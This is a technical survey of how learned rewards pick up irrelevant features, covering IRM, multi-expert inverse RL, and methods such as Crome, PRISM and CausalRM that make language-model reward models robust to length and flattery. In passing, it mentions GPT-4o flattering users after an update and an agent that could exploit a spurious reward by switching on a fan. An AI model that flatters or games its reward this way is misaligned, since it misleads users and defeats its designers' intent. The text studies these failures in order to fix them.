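| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

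Training on both reasons and choices worked better than training on choices alone, but plain regularisation did at least as well as adding reasons on all four measures. Combining reasons with regularisation kept the greatest distance from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues use reasons much as RFP does, as something extra to predict, and their reward model can still fit choices using other features. They did not test the model after changing an irrelevant feature, so their results do not show whether human reasons reduce spurious correlations.

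### When people misreport what they care about

People can be wrong about their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences in quality.

Wu tested something similar with 50 people who compared chatbot answers. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for a justification secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had rejected an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised it after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Some justifications matched the original choice, which suggests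 that people sometimes remembered more than they reported. The result shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence about what caused a choice, but the 91% is not an estimate of how often ordinary reasons are wrong, because the swaps were deliberate deceptions about unfamiliar text.

ReCouPLe could do worse with a false reason than with no reason. Suppose an annotator prefers large cubes but says "because it is red", and every large cube in the training data is red. The losses then train the model to predict the choices from colour and penalise it for using size. Every choice is consistent with the stated reason, so nothing in the training data reveals the mistake. If some pairs have swapped colours, the annotator will sometimes choose a blue cube, and the stated reason will be visibly false.

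Incomplete reasons are probably more common. An annotator may prefer a clip for the size of the cube and the smoothness of the motion, but mention only size. The equality loss then penalises the model for rewarding smoothness. The inequality loss does not, as long as size accounts for more of the preference, so it is the safer choice when people have several reasons for a decision.

Masked IRL has some protection against a misleading instruction because the demonstrations are a second source of evidence. Suppose someone says "stay away from the laptop" but is bothered by the robot coming near their face. The mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, but the demonstrated paths curve around the face. If the laptop's position varies independently of the person's, the model will fit these paths worse with the mask than without it. A designer who sees this can ask the person again or lower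 the penalty. If the laptop is always in front of the person, the fit stays the same, so the designer won't notice the mistake.

The designer can also check a stated reason with another comparison. If an annotator says they chose a clip because the cube was larger, the designer can show them one clip with a large blue cube and another with a small red one. The annotator's choice doesn't depend on how well they understand their own reasons. It also adds one of the swapped pairs that the training data lacked.

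## Comparing several demonstrators or environments

Comparing data from several training settings, such as different demonstrators or factories, can reveal irrelevant features that nobody has thought of. A relevant feature should predict good behaviour in the same way in every setting, while a spurious correlation often varies in strength. Showing an annotator a pair with swapped colours, by contrast, works only if the designer already suspects colour.

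### What pooling hides

Suppose annotators in two factories compare pairs of cubes, one red and one blue, and always prefer the larger. The robot's camera correctly identifies the larger cube in only 75% of pairs. The larger cube is red in 80% of pairs in the first factory and 90% in the second, whether or not the camera is right.

If the designer pools equal amounts of data from both factories, the red cube is the larger one in 85% of pairs, so colour is a better guide than the camera. A Bradley-Terry model given both cues learns to add about 1.10 to the score of the cube that looks larger to the camera and 1.73 to the score of the red cube, so it always gives the red cube the higher score. It is right 85% of the time on the training data, but only 10% of the time in a third factory where the larger cube is red in 10% of pairs.

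Separate data from each factory would have revealed the problem. The camera is right 75% of the time in both factories, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Pooling the data gives a single figure of 85% for colour, which hides the difference between the factories.

The percentages come from an experiment with coloured handwritten digits by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They point out that researchers routinely shuffle data from different sources to make the training and test sets look alike, which destroys information about what is stable across sources.

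Comparing settings is most useful when the model's input lacks information that the labels depend on. With a perfect camera, the pooled data would be enough to show that size determines every label. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise expect pooled training to do well when people label exactly what the model sees and apply the same standard everywhere, and the model can fit their labels perfectly. Pooled training can still need data from many environments.

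### One predictor for every setting

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, splits the model into two parts. A representation $\varphi$ extracts features from the input, and a predictor $w$ turns these features into a score. If $L_e$ is the loss in training setting $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} L_e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

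This problem has two levels, because checking a candidate $\varphi$ means finding the best predictor for each setting, and the same $w$ has to be best in all of them. If $\varphi$ passes on only colour, the best score difference between a red and a blue cube is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first factory and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second, so no single $w$ is best in both. If $\varphi$ passes on only the camera's reading, the best difference is 1.10 in both factories, so it meets the condition. A $\varphi$ that passes on nothing also meets the condition, but it predicts worse.

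Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They fix $w$ at 1, which makes $\varphi$ the score itself, and minimise

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_e(w \cdot \varphi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The derivative is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not improve the fit in that setting. A colour-only model fitted to the pooled data is too confident in the first factory and not confident enough in the second. Its derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalties total $0.015\lambda$. Without the penalty, the colour-only model's total loss over the two factories is 0.28 lower than a camera-only model's. With the penalty included, the camera-only model has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

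In the digit experiment, a network trained on pooled data was 87.4% accurate in the training settings and 17.1% accurate after the colour correlation reversed. With the IRM penalty, it was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the reversed data. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment used accuracy on the reversed data to help choose IRM's training options, and a real project would not have that data.

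A more familiar way to use several settings is to minimise the loss in the worst one:

$$\min_{\varphi} \max_e L_e(\varphi).$$

In the cube example, the first factory is the worst case for any model that favours red cubes. The best model for that factory adds 1.10 for the camera's choice and 1.39 for red, so it still follows colour when the two disagree. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a worst-case solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the settings' losses. Reweighting the factories cannot help here, because red is a better guide than the camera in both. Worst-case training prepares a model for mixtures of the settings it has seen, whereas IRM is meant to work in settings outside those mixtures too.

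### Treating demonstrators as settings

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied IRM to inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They assume that all the demonstrators pursue the same goal but also have their own preferences. Switching demonstrators therefore counts as an intervention that changes the preferences reflected in the data but not the goal. Pooling the demonstrations labels all of this behaviour "expert", so a common preference can look like part of the goal.

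They see a problem with worst-case training here too. The demonstrator with the highest loss may be the one with the most unusual habits, and training would then concentrate on fitting those habits.

For maximum-entropy IRL, let the reward be a weighted sum of learned features, $r(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s)$, and let $\varphi(\tau)$ be the features added up over a trajectory. Ovinnikov and colleagues show that the IRM penalty for setting $e$ is then

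$$\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim D_e}[\varphi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}[\varphi(\tau)] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $D_e$ contains the demonstrations from that setting and $p$ is the model's own distribution over trajectories. This is the squared gap between the demonstrator's average features and the model's. In the taxi example, the same gap served as the gradient for the weights, but there it was an average over all the drivers.

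If $n$ demonstrators act in the same environment, the model's average $\mu$ is the same for all of them. Writing $m_e$ for each demonstrator's average and $\bar m$ for the mean of these averages, the penalties add up to

$$\sum_e \lVert m_e - \mu \rVert^2 = n \lVert \bar m - \mu \rVert^2 + \sum_e \lVert m_e - \bar m \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the mismatch between the model and the demonstrators as a group. The second is the disagreement among the demonstrators, which training can reduce only by changing the features. The penalty therefore favours features that have the same average for every demonstrator, such as "reached the goal" when they all get there, over features like "took the upper corridor" when only one of them did.

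The penalty can also remove relevant features. If one person spills coffee on 5% of trips and another on 20%, the penalty discourages the model from using spills as a feature, although both people were trying to avoid them. The method therefore needs demonstrators who are about equally good at everything that matters.

### From a gridworld to walking robots

In the paper's first experiment, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, and three groups of demonstrators take different paths. The text gives 40, 10 and 1 trajectories for the groups, while the figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3. In either case, pooling the trajectories gives more common paths a higher reward. If chance affects the paths equally, the maximum-entropy formula makes the reward of the most common path $\ln 40 = 3.7$ higher than that of the rarest, or 4.9 higher with the caption's numbers, although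 all three paths reach the goal.

When $\varphi$ is a single number, it is the reward itself, and the penalty pushes the model to give every group the same average reward. The maps of the learned rewards are consistent with this. The pooled reward and one with an ordinary penalty on large weights both overfitted to the demonstrated paths, whereas the reward learned with the invariance penalty reflected all three paths.

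Giving each group equal weight would also remove the effect of popularity, but in a second grid with 50 trajectories from each of five groups, the pooled reward still overfitted to the paths. The invariance penalty recovered the general increase in reward towards the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues expect such a reward to remain useful when obstacles appear, but they did not test this and judged the gridworld results from the maps.

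The larger experiments used five simulated robots that walk, run or hop. For each robot, the researchers took ten trajectories from one trained policy and varied them by adding random noise to 30% of the actions. They learned a reward from these trajectories and used it to train a new policy in a simulator with altered physics. The table shows the new policies' true return when the robots' body masses were changed. These rewards were learned with AIRL, which learns by distinguishing expert transitions from the policy's own. The smoothness penalty discourages the learned function from changing sharply when its input changes slightly.

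| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The spreads are large. If they are standard deviations over the five training runs, the invariance penalty's lead of 686 points over smoothness on Ant has a standard error of about 820. Smoothness did slightly better on Hopper. The invariance penalty shows no clear advantage over the better of the two alternatives on any robot in this table.

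The results across all the experiments are more convincing. Ovinnikov and colleagues also changed the joints' range of motion, the motors' range and the friction, and they repeated everything with two other learning algorithms. The invariance penalty had the highest average return in 55 of the 60 combinations. These combinations are not independent tests, since the researchers probably used the same learned rewards for several kinds of altered physics.

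Tuning may explain part of the lead. The researchers tried four strengths of the invariance penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty, and chose the best of each for each robot. Even if all the strengths were equally good, the best of four noisy averages would beat the best of two by about half a standard error. They also chose the strengths using the true reward, which isn't available to a designer who needs to learn one. They say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set the strength.

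A more basic problem is that the robot experiments contain no identifiable irrelevant feature. The demonstrations came from one policy with random noise, so no group had a habit that the reward should ignore, and the paper doesn't say how the ten trajectories were divided into settings. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that random subsets of one dataset don't count as different settings because they follow the same distribution. The penalty may instead have helped by discouraging features whose averages differed between trajectories by chance, which is useful with only ten trajectories. Assigning the trajectories to settings at random would test this explanation. The gridworlds provide better evidence about habits, but they are small and their results are visual.

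### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

IRM can need data from many settings. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses it with unlimited data from each setting, using a model in which relevant features relate to the label in the same way everywhere and irrelevant ones do not. When the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more settings than irrelevant features. Otherwise its solution relies on irrelevant features.

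For example, suppose there are two factories and two irrelevant features, redness and shininess. The larger cubes are on average 1 unit redder and 2 units shinier in the first factory, and 2 units redder and 1 unit shinier in the second. Each difference changes between factories, but the sum of redness and shininess is on average 3 units higher for the larger cubes in both. If the sum is also equally noisy in both, IRM cannot distinguish it from a relevant feature. In a third factory, the sum would usually differ by another amount, so IRM could rule it out. But images can contain hundreds of irrelevant features, and few projects have hundreds of demonstrators.

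When the mixture is not linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can nearly minimise the penalised loss and match the ideal predictor on the training settings, yet behave like a pooled model in settings that are different enough. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is almost zero. This is especially worrying for a reward model, because policy training searches for states outside the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that several alternatives to IRM have the same weaknesses.

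Kamath and colleagues found a problem with the gradient penalty itself. In terms of the cubes, suppose the camera is right 90% of the time, and colour is right 80% of the time in one factory and 75% in the other. The table shows the loss in a third factory where colour is right only 10% of the time. (The loss is half the squared error, and a constant guess of zero scores 0.5.)

| Training method | Loss with colours reversed |
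|---|---|
| Two-level IRM problem | 0.18 |
| Pooling | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty at unlimited strength | 0.38 |

The gradient penalty did worse than pooling because it measures only whether rescaling all the scores would improve the fit. The resulting model is too confident when the camera and colour agree, and too unsure when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly, however strong the colour correlation is, so the model's penalty is zero in every such factory. Adding more factories in which colour is right more than 72% of the time would not change which model the method chooses.

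In practice, the damage was smaller than this calculation suggests. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digit images with these correlations, the gradient penalty did about as well as pooling. On the original digit task, the penalty clearly did better, even with randomly chosen training options. But if they had selected the network that performed best in the training settings, it would have done worse than a constant guess on the reversed data.

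The strict version of the penalty is also sensitive to sampling error. In one example, the first cue was 75% accurate in all three settings. Changing these accuracies to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% was enough for the strict penalty to produce a constant prediction. Differences this small can arise by chance in any finite dataset. A moderate penalty can tolerate them, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose its strength.

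Some of these problems can be fixed. The gradient penalty causes the cancelling errors, and the two-level problem solves that example correctly. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition. On two versions of the coloured-digit task, its test loss was 0.64 and 0.29, compared with 0.69 and 0.47 for the best results with the original penalty and 1.44 and 0.73 for pooling. The improvement on the first version is small, since always guessing even odds also gives a loss of 0.69.

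IRM also requires a record of which setting each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which learns to divide the examples into settings using additional information about each one. A project that did not record its demonstrators' names might use the date or location instead. All of these tests used prediction tasks, so they do not show how well the repairs would work for a reward model.

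### When several experts determine the reward

In a separate line of work, the experts share exactly the same reward but act in environments with different dynamics. The learner must find a reward that explains every expert's behaviour.

The junction example shows how a second environment helps. With the original wiring, "left" led to a room worth 1, and a shaped reward that penalised pressing "right" by 0.9 fitted the expert perfectly. If someone swaps the wires, the expert presses "right" in a new demonstration. The shaped reward still favours "left", so the new demonstration rules it out.

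Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when two environments are enough in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the learner knows each expert's policy $\pi$ and that experts also value some randomness, with weight $\alpha$. Every reward that explains one expert then has the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

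where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ can be any function of the state. One expert therefore leaves one unknown number per state. A second expert gives another equation for the same reward, with its own $v$. Together the two equations fix the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

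Each row of blocks belongs to one of the $k$ actions, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. There are $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns, and the 1 is subtracted because behaviour cannot determine the constant. The condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, and for two versions of a 100-state grid that differed in the probability that the agent's moves went astray.

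Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount future rewards differently. One expert is not enough even to transfer a reward to a slightly different discount factor, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

However, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward completely if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the wind. A bonus for windy weather would not change any expert's behaviour, so the demonstrations cannot rule it out. The bonus does no harm while the wind is outside the agent's control, but in a building with a fan, the agent might turn the fan on to collect it.

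A learned reward can still transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is safe to use there if watching an expert in that environment would add no information about it. In a grid with wind, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough for transfer to other wind patterns, and more experts added nothing. Restricting the reward to a few known features also makes it easier to identify. In a model of a company's investments, two experts were not enough to identify a general reward over 400 states, but they were enough to identify one with three features.

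*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows why such guarantees can fail when the learner has only demonstrations. In its example, one of two states has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The agent's actions have almost no effect in either training environment, although the environments differ just enough to meet the rank condition. The experts therefore behave nearly at random, and a reward with the sign flipped explains their behavior almost as well as the true one. In a new environment where the agent can stay in the state with reward 1, a policy trained on the flipped reward tends to leave it.

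### Choosing which environments to demonstrate in

Some environments reveal more about the reward than others, so a designer can choose which ones to use for demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first collects demonstrations from each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

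They prove that the loss from using the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, this rate does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from. If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, more demonstrations cannot reduce the resulting error.

Experiments with small random environments used 100 demonstrations and measured the largest loss of return over 1,000 new environments. When the training environments all differed by similar amounts, the loss was 0.182 with one environment, 0.032 when cycling through ten and 0.029 when choosing among them, so variety mattered far more than careful selection. Selection helped more when some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual, with losses of 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126 respectively. The selection figures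 come from a version that skipped the first phase and did slightly better than the full method.

When the method could choose from 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in the mazes it selected did as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same. Villin and colleagues tested only environments with few states and rewards that are linear in known features, so these results may not hold for camera images.

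### What data to collect

The easiest step is to record the demonstrator, place, equipment and date for each example before shuffling the data. Nobody knows in advance which of these will help distinguish a demonstrator's habits from the goal.

The settings should differ as much as possible in features that might be irrelevant. If the larger cube were red in 75% of pairs in one factory and 95% in the other, the pooled figure would still be 85%, but the penalty on the colour-only model would be four times as large, so a $\lambda$ of about 5 would be enough instead of 19. Ten noisy recordings of one person add much less than recordings of two people with different habits. If every factory paints its large cubes red, the designer has to repaint some cubes or make altered copies.

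The demonstrators must all have the same goal. If one driver slows down near pedestrians and another does not, an invariance penalty treats slowing down as a personal habit. The designer should give everyone the same instructions and ask them about any behaviour that differs before training a model to ignore it.

Environments are more informative when the expert's choices have consequences and the usual route is sometimes blocked. It also helps to include cases where the expert should be indifferent, such as the unsolvable mazes or, for the cubes, pairs of equal size but different colours. If annotators choose red half the time, they don't value colour.

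Because IRM can fail when irrelevant features outnumber settings, it makes sense to remove unnecessary inputs first. The designer should also keep at least two unusual settings out of training, preferably ones where the suspected correlations reverse. The designer can use one to choose the strength of the penalty and the other to test whether the finished reward model does better than one trained on the pooled data.

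## Reward models for language models

For a chatbot, the state is a prompt $x$ together with a response $y$. People or other language models compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model $r(x,y)$ learns from their choices through the Bradley-Terry formula. Length, formatting and flattery can be the irrelevant features here, as colour was for the cubes. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can get 80% of the pairs right just by counting words.

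In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

### When length is a sign of substance

Length is harder to treat as irrelevant than colour because only padding is irrelevant. Words are padding if someone could cut them without losing anything the user needs. Formatting is also irrelevant only in some cases, since numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow but add nothing to a one-line answer. Agreeing with the user is right when the user is right, so agreement or praise is irrelevant only when it would stay the same if the user were wrong.

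The direction of length bias also depends on the data. Chatbot reward models usually favour long answers, but Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models trained on mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions. A fixed penalty on length would have made that bias worse.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes these features as partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so a model that can no longer use one may rely on another. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), some researchers have responded by weakening the influence of irrelevant features, and others by strengthening the influence of relevant ones.

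### Pairing answers with the wrong question

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, makes a reward model rely less on features it can judge without reading the prompt. For each prompt, RRM adds the two responses to each of two other prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one response is on topic, and RRM labels it the winner. In the other six, both responses are off topic, and RRM labels them a tie. A model that prefers long responses gets many of these pairs wrong. The designer doesn't have to name length or any other irrelevant feature, but has to assume that even the rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

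Liu and colleagues present a proof that training on these pairs removes the influence of such features. The result is too strong. Let $t$ be 1 if a response is on topic and 0 if it is not, let quality and length be numbers from 0 upwards, and consider the reward

$$r = t \cdot (1 + \text{quality} + \text{length}).$$

Every off-topic response scores 0 and every on-topic response scores at least 1, so this reward agrees with all 14 added labels. It still prefers the longer of two equally good on-topic responses, because the added pairs rule out "longer is better whatever the question" but not "longer is better if the answer is on topic". A network may be less likely to learn the second rule because it is more complicated, but it can still learn it from the original comparisons if the preferred responses are mostly longer.

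The method raised accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. The rewards also led to better chatbots, as described below.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Crome, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, strengthens the influence of relevant features. It builds its training data as follows.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy.
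2. It rewrites a rejected answer to improve one of these qualities, or a preferred answer to make one worse, and tries to leave everything else alone. The better version gets the winning label.
3. The system pairs two answers, original or rewritten, with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model filters the new pairs. Crome keeps a pair only if that model's predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label, so training concentrates on pairs that the ordinary model gets wrong or is unsure about.

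The researchers started with about 60,000 comparisons from a dataset called UltraFeedback and ended with about 3.5 times as many. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(d)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

where $d$ is the difference in score between the two answers and $\lambda = 1$. In the first sum, $d$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second sum is smallest when tied answers score the same. (The paper prints an extra minus sign before the tie term, which would push the two scores apart, but its explanation makes the intention clear.)

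The reasoning is that good answers have a few relevant qualities and many irrelevant features, so the qualities are easier to list. In an idealised model with yes-or-no features, the researchers prove that the error in the learned reward grows mainly with the number of relevant qualities and only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

However, the proof assumes that changing a relevant quality never changes an irrelevant feature, which is false for length. If Gemini makes an answer about the causes of a war more complete by adding two causes, the answer also gets longer, so the model learns from the pair both that more complete answers are better and that longer answers are better. The researchers recognise this problem and use the ties to counteract it, but the ties leave the same gap as in RRM. According to the paper, they teach the model to reward bullet points only when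 the answer is relevant to the question, rather than to ignore bullet points.

### What Crome improved

The table shows how accurately three reward models, all built on the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, pick the better of two answers. The last column gives results on reWordBench (Wu et al., 2025), which applies 28 kinds of change to RewardBench examples, such as paraphrasing, adding quotation marks, inserting typing errors or appending a random web address. Most of these changes keep the meaning, so a good reward model should pick the same answer. The original data was not public, so the Crome researchers rebuilt the benchmark from its description.

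| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench, average | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench, reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly worse than the others on held-out comparisons from its own training source but much better on altered text, so a designer who looked only at held-out accuracy would have rejected it.

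The paper reports that Crome outperformed RRM by up to 5.4 percentage points on RewardBench, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. In the table, which averages three training runs, the gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. Part of the safety gain is due to RRM doing worse than the ordinary model. Crome's safety score was 9.7 points higher than the ordinary model's.

Crome's average lead over RRM on RewardBench also depends on the setup, ranging from 1.1 to 5.5 points across three language models and two types of reward model. Reinforcement learning normally uses reward models that score each answer separately. With a Gemma model of this type, Crome led by 2.0 points on average but did 3.3 points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions.

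The researchers also compared several ways of making ties. The Crome variant trained only on rewritten qualities, without ties, performed worst. Ties on unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. The ties that worked best on reWordBench were made by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its original style. Crome trained with these ties beat RRM by 12.5% on that benchmark.

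This second kind comes closer to the invariance the designer wants, because both answers are on topic and should differ only in style. But it depends on accurate rewriting, and the researchers found that the rewritten content did not fully match. Paraphrasing can also lose or change facts. If a rewrite introduces an error and the training data still labels the pair a tie, the model learns to ignore that error.

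*DynaCF* (2026) therefore changes surface cues with simple substitution rules instead of having a language model rewrite the text freely, and keeps only copies that stay close to the original. In mathematics and code, a copy must also preserve elements such as numbers. These restrictions make a change of meaning less likely, but the rules can alter only cues that someone thought of, so the method loses Crome's main advantage.

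Crome's lead over RRM depended partly on the quality of the rewriting model. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, the lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than copy the rewriting model's knowledge. This is reasonable, but switching to the weaker model eliminated more than half of the lead on reWordBench.

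### PRISM: penalising listed shortcuts

Ye and colleagues ask the designer to list the irrelevant features, which they call shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, measures some with simple rules, such as the number of characters or the share of distinct words. GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let $\phi_j(y)$ be the value of shortcut $j$ for a response $y$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

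$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2,$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\phi_j(y_w)-\phi_j(y_l))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and shortcut $j$ within a batch of training examples. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference in shortcut $j$ must be to count. $K$ is 1 when the two responses match on every shortcut and close to 0 when they differ greatly on all of them.

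The paper derives $K$ from a theory of group invariance, but $K$ depends only on the shortcuts, so this term does not directly penalise a reward that depends on length. It requires a larger difference in score when two responses have similar shortcuts, which gives these pairs more weight in training. This makes sense because length cannot explain a choice between two equally long answers. But Ye and colleagues keep $\lambda_1$ at 0.1 or below, so a perfectly matched pair gets at most 11% more weight than a completely unmatched one. Most of the invariance must therefore come from the correlation penalty.

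The correlation penalty can penalize a correct reward, as the earlier example with four responses showed. PRISM's list increases this risk because it includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. Annotators often choose an answer because it is more helpful, so a good reward should correlate with helpfulness. But the penalty's weight stays at 0.1 or below, which probably limits the harm.

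PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same datasets. The best earlier method of that size in the comparison scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that varies the style of answers, PRISM averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. Ye and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs, so it is hard to tell whether leads of less than a point are meaningful.

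PRISM's scores also had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench, while an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. However, PRISM got only 46.9% right at the benchmark's hardest level, where the better answer has the plainer style. That is worse than guessing, and five of the 12 other models did better, the best reaching 53.0%. Removing the average correlation with listed shortcuts did not stop style from misleading the model on these hardest comparisons.

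### CausalRM: splitting the representation

CausalRM, by Yang and colleagues, needs neither a list of shortcuts nor rewritten answers. A language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $h$. The method maps this to two smaller random vectors, $z^c$ with 128 numbers and $z^n$ with 512. Only $z^c$, the kept part, determines the reward. The discarded part, $z^n$, is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length. Training solves

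$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{KL}}^c + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_n L_{\text{KL}}^n - \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from the kept part.
- $L_{\text{KL}}^c$ and $L_{\text{KL}}^n$ are information bottlenecks. They measure how far the distribution of each part is from standard random noise, so storing information in either part has a cost.
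- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error when a small network reconstructs $h$ from both parts together.
- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of an adversary, which tries to predict people's choices from the discarded part.

Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its loss and the rest of the model to increase that loss. In practice, training does this by reversing the adversary's gradient before it reaches the rest of the model.

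### Does the split remove length?

Suppose people's choices in the training data correlate with length because the better answers happen to be longer. Length then helps predict the choices, so if it is in the discarded part, the adversary will use it and training will push it out. The reconstruction loss favours storing length somewhere, and the Bradley-Terry loss favours storing it in the kept part. All three therefore favour putting length where the reward can use it. The adversary makes the discarded part useless for predicting choices, but it does not remove irrelevant features from the kept part, because none of the losses distinguishes a relevant feature from an irrelevant one that predicts the labels.

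The bottleneck on the kept part is the only term that penalizes keeping a feature, and it removes a feature only if this penalty is larger than the reduction in loss the feature provides. For a rough estimate, suppose each pair has one long answer and one short one. Storing whether an answer is long or short takes one bit per answer, or 0.69 nats, the unit of the loss. Yang and colleagues set $\lambda_c$ to 0.001, so the penalty for the pair is about 0.0014. If people choose the long answer 60% of the time, knowing the lengths lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by 0.020, about 14 times the penalty. The bottleneck would discard length only if people chose the long answer less than about 53% of the time. A stronger bottleneck would raise this threshold, but it would also discard relevant features that matter in only a few comparisons.

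Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the kept part contains the relevant features and nothing else. Two of these conditions are that the data come from several environments in which the irrelevant features vary enough, and that the kept part has the same distribution in every environment. They are close to the assumptions behind comparing several training settings, but CausalRM's training objective doesn't use environments or enforce the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this training removes length from the kept part.

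### CausalRM's tests

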